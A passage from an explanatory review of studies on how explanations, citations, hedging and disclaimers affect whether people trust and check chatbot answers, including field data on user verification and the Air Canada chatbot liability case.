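| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

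Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. They also discouraged follow-up questions, because a fluent explanation made even a false answer seem complete. When the chatbot gave no sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer that had no explanation, compared with 28% when the answer had one.

Sources on their own raised people's agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so average accuracy rose from about 45% to 53%. All the sources were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate, so people who opened them could often find the mistake in a wrong answer.

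Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer, but they were right more often than people who had sources but didn't open any (37% of the time compared with 24%). The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not have caused all of that difference.

Some mistakes were visible in the explanation itself. In the example about Brazil, the chatbot wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million, roughly half of the continent's total of about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The comparison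 isn't perfect, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which questions had contradictions. Still, a contradiction gives people evidence about a particular answer, which a fixed disclaimer can't do because it appears on every answer.

Another option is to explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Si et al. (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that this reduced people's over-reliance on the model, but did not clearly work better than giving them a search engine. Adding the AI's explanations to search results was no better than giving people the search results alone.

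### Citations as source cues

Citations let users check an answer, but they also act as a source cue, making the answer look scholarly whether or not the linked pages support it. Li and Aral separated these two roles by randomly varying whether an answer had references and whether those references were valid. References made people trust the answer more and made them more willing to share it. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones did.

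People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results, but this engagement evidently didn't make them trust invalid references any less. Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they could tell true ones from false ones. Their result shows that people failed to judge the references, but an answer with a broken reference can still be correct.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant web pages, and others were random pages that had come up for earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five.

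The results for random citations are less clear. According to the paper's summary, random citations raised trust too, but its analysis shows that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. So some people noticed that the sources were irrelevant.

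People didn't check most citations, even though they only had to move the mouse over the number to see the web address. About 42% of the participants who saw citations did this at least once, but they did it for less than 10% of the answers that had citations. Those who checked also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts, though what people found when they checked could also have caused the doubts.

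A missing citation can also be a cue. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 29 participants said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Rejecting answers for that reason is a mistake when the answer is correct but lacks a link.

### Who checks in practice

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than usual. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations that users had shared or agreed to release. They used a language model to classify each user's next message as accepting the answer, asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing it.

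The chatbots often referred to authorities, with phrases such as "studies show," without linking to a source. Among the exchanges in which the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or a similar authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these mentions made mistakes, and a rough correction lowers the 31.9% to about 21%. The published records may also be missing some links that users saw.

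Users questioned or disputed about 29% of these answers. The odds that a user asked for evidence instead of simply moving on were only about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. Biswas and Lin could not randomly assign which answers were hedged, so the difference may arise because difficult questions produce both cautious answers and sceptical users. They also couldn't see whether people opened a link or searched elsewhere, or whether the answers were correct, so an increase in questioning doesn't show that people questioned the answers that were wrong.

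Users checked answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of longer conversations where users were most sceptical, they questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was right half the time, let them use any other source, and recorded the pages they visited. Participants were similarly divided, with some checking almost everything and others nothing. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Easy access to a search engine did not stop people from accepting wrong answers.

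People also agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm than when it was neutral. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues didn't assign people to either method, so this doesn't show that asking another chatbot is the better way to check.

A disclaimer can change behaviour only among people who sometimes check chatbot answers, because those who always check don't need it and those who never check will probably ignore it. People who sometimes check would benefit most from knowing which answers to check.

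### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

Many people now get AI answers from a company's customer service chatbot or a hospital's assistant. They are usually trying to get something done, such as changing a flight, and may assume the organisation vouches for the answer. Blanchard and colleagues found very little research on such chatbots, so most of their evidence comes from general AI search and question-answering.

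One review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main comparison examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism. So when a warning reduces reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people found a mistake or just became more suspicious.

The reviewers see more promise in telling users where an AI tends to fail. In one set of experiments, such descriptions helped people spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. An airline could, for example, warn customers that its chatbot is reliable on baggage sizes but often wrong about refunds. This simple form of varying warning doesn't require the software to estimate the chance of error for each answer. But none of the studies compared different subjects within one experiment, so nobody has shown that customers would check refund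 answers more and baggage answers less.

A disclaimer may also give an organisation less legal protection than it hopes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held Air Canada responsible for the answer.
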